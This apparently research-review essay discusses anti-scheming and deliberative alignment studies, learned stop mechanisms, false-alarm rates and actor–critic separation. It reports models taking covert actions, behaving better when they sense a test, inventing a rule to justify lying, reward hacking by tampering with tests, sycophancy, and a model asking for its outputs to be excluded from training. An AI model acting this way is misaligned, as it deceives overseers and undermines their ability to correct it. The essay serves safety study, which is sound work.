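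Covert actions may have fallen partly because the models behaved better when they recognised a test. After the training, both models said in about 5% of cases that someone was testing their alignment or honesty, roughly double o3's earlier rate. Covert actions became more common when researchers removed such statements from the reasoning and rarer when they added them. Even if o3 never acted covertly in those cases, this would explain at most five of the 12.6 percentage points by which its rate of covert action fell. Awareness that the model didn't put into words could explain more.

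The problem remains. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses both models' awareness of being tested and whether test results hold outside the test. It supplements its fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits.

In the remaining failures, according to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, the models sometimes ignored the rules and sometimes quoted a rule and then broke it. In rare cases they invented a rule requiring them to lie. Hobbhahn suspects that reinforcement learning also rewards motivated reasoning, in which the model finds a reason to treat a case as an exception because it is rewarded for finishing the task. This is an intuition that his team hasn't studied in detail. If he is right, giving a model more time to reconsider would also give it more time to find an excuse for breaking the rules.

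The results partly answer the objection about badly aligned systems. According to the abstract of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the method largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that earlier training had given them. External rules can apparently override some bad goals, but the researchers still found misbehaviour when they searched harder.

### What a second sample reveals

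In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning written by larger ones, then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For a significant fraction of the requests on which a model had failed, more than half of its answers were safe. This supports Herd's first premise, since the models usually behaved well on those requests even though a single answer had gone wrong.

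To choose among the eight answers, Pathmanathan and Huang compared the trained model with the original version of the same model. They ran each answer through both and measured how similar the hidden states were at the last token:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{h_{\text{trained}} \cdot h_{\text{original}}}{\lVert h_{\text{trained}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{original}}\rVert}$$

Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity scores, as if the model had reverted to its earlier behaviour. Choosing the answer with the lowest similarity cut the success of attacks by 28% to 35% on three safety tests, but it also lowered maths scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%. The safety gains persisted after reinforcement learning.

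Choosing the answer the model was most certain of had the opposite effect, making attacks 46% to 87% more successful. Low confidence can help flag a wrong fact, but here a reviewer that selected confident answers would have helped attackers.

### Rules or a learned stop?

These studies are about reasoning with written rules, and they provide little evidence about a learned stop. In the cipher example, o1 refuses before it has begun an answer, so there is nothing to interrupt. The anti-scheming tests are more relevant, because an agent may be several steps into a task when it reaches the forbidden one. But they count how often the agent acts covertly, and don't distinguish between an agent that starts towards a covert action then stops and one that never considers it.

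The reinforcement learning stage may still have produced something like a learned stop, since it rewarded only the actions and never the reasoning, according to *Can you just train models not to scheme?* Training another model on the same tasks without the rules would help separate the effect of a learned stop from that of the rules. Elaborate deliberation may not be important either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which training examples with simple reasoning made models about as safe as examples with elaborate reasoning.

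*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) criticises the usual training for focusing on making safe answers more likely, and proposes teaching models to check whether an answer is safe. This is closer to a warning signal, and would give a model at least the first part of a stop-and-reconsider mechanism.

### Better stopping also means more capable systems

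Catching and fixing mistakes would help an agent carry out a cyberattack as much as it would help it develop a vaccine. Suppose either project has five steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole project correctly 59% of the time. If it catches and fixes half of its mistakes, that rises to 77%.

Herd concedes that even a small acceleration of AI could be disastrous. But he argues that companies are already working on these skills because reliable agents are worth money, and that AI would be more useful for safety research if it made fewer convincing mistakes. The first argument is a persuasive reason to expect the work to happen, but it doesn't show that the work is good. Herd says only that he leans towards thinking it is.

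A commenter on *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* suggests instead training for high ability and low metacognition, and measuring how much performance is lost. The commenter points out that AI is already a very strong mathematical assistant without much apparent self-awareness. This approach might suit mathematics, where a separate program can check the result. It is less attractive for an agent that sends emails and deletes files, because the agent would be less able to catch its own mistakes.

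Another commenter notes that reasoning models brought better refusals but also more *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in the grader, as in Herd's unit-test example). Better reasoning can therefore make some misbehaviour more common even as it improves refusals.

### Flattery and false alarms

Better stopping may also do little about *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One reader argued that if training rewards pleasing answers, better metacognition would reduce slop in coding but only slightly in conversation. Herd agreed that this incentive would remain, but replied that it matters less for agents that do people's work, since their users need correct results more than compliments.

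A learned stop could even make sycophancy worse. Suppose the reward is the user's approval, and honest criticism of a business plan brings less approval than expected. The prediction error is negative, so a mechanism like the NoGo pathway, working as designed, would learn to suppress honest criticism.

A more practical objection is that people may switch off a mechanism that keeps interrupting them with false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, and the mechanism catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 5% of the others. Its sensitivity is excellent (a d' of 3.3), but it still stops the agent needlessly about 50 times a day. A busy user might well turn it off and lose the protection entirely.

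Herd's idea of matching the review to the importance of the decision would reduce the number of needless stops. If only a fifth of the actions are irreversible and the review covers only those, the needless stops fall to about ten a day. If a second model then checks each alarm and wrongly upholds one in ten of the false ones, about one needless stop a day reaches the user. This resembles the fast pause and slower check that Schmidt and Berke proposed for the brain. The second model would also dismiss some alarms about real dangers, so it has to be good at distinguishing them from false alarms.

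### Who trains the stop signal?

The sycophancy example shows that a stop mechanism is only as good as the signal that trains it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a theory of the brain that illustrates this problem. According to the magazine Asterisk, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the rewards. Within the learning subsystem, circuits he calls *Thought Assessors* learn to predict how the steering subsystem will respond to a thought. If they predict a very negative response, the brain drops the thought and generates another. Asterisk describes the theory as serious but "far from validated in its details".

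A reader asked Byrnes why the brain would keep generating and assessing separate. He answered that the generator (the actor) and the assessor (the critic) have conflicting aims, because the actor looks for whatever the critic rates highly. If V(a) is the critic's rating of action a and R is the true reward, then

$$\text{critic: adjust } V \text{ to reduce } \big(R - V(a)\big)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{actor: choose } a \text{ to increase } V(a)$$

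Suppose deleting someone's photographs has a true reward of −1. The critic learns to rate it at −1, and the actor learns to avoid it. But if the actor's learning could also change V, it could raise the rating of the deletion to 1, then 100, and so on without limit, instead of finding a better action. The critic would then never warn against the deletion. Byrnes calls this *wireheading* and notes that people can do it to some extent.

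The two can share some sources of information. In OpAL, the mathematical model of the Go and NoGo pathways, a single prediction error trains both the critic and the actors. The critic's estimate stays reliable because its learning rule only moves it towards the reward, which comes from outside.

*Brain-inspired LLM alignment* proposes a version of Byrnes's design for language models. The model would generate several candidate thoughts, each about a sentence long. Extra outputs on the same network, trained separately from the start, would score each thought for qualities such as honesty and harmlessness. A fixed, human-written formula would combine the scores, and the model would keep the best thought only if its total was positive. The paper reports no test results, and its design only partly separates generating thoughts from scoring them. The scoring outputs rely on hidden states from the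 network that generates the thoughts, so training the generator could change those states.

The routes for language models differ in how well they keep the judge out of the actor's reach.

| Route | What judges the action during use | Can training the actor change the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a fixed, separate model | the separate model | no |
| Review by a fresh copy | the same parameters in a new context | yes |
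| Probe on hidden states | a separately trained classifier | indirectly, by changing the hidden states |
| PAWM, which warns agents of pitfalls | a separately trained model | no, but both may be rewarded for the same thing |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | the model's own second thoughts | yes |
| Deliberative alignment and RLBF | the model's own reasoning or retraction | yes, although a separate model assigns the reward in training |

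The last row shows why rewarding only actions is a sensible precaution. If the grader also scored the reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that gets a high score. But rewarding actions still shapes the reasoning indirectly, which is how motivated reasoning could arise.

PAWM shows that separate parameters aren't enough. It was rewarded when the agent completed the task. If a grader counts code as finished whenever the tests pass, a critic trained this way would learn that tampering with the tests is not a pitfall. The critic needs a reward that reflects the harm, even when the task looks complete.

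The actor can also influence the critic by choosing which situations the critic learns from. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape future models. It sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, but at other times went ahead anyway. It also asked for some of its outputs to be left out of training or given a negative reward. Those requests may have been well meant, but a model with worse aims could use the same understanding of training to keep its bad behaviour out of the critic's training data. Developers can limit this by choosing some of the training situations themselves, including ones where tampering with the tests is the easiest way to finish the task.
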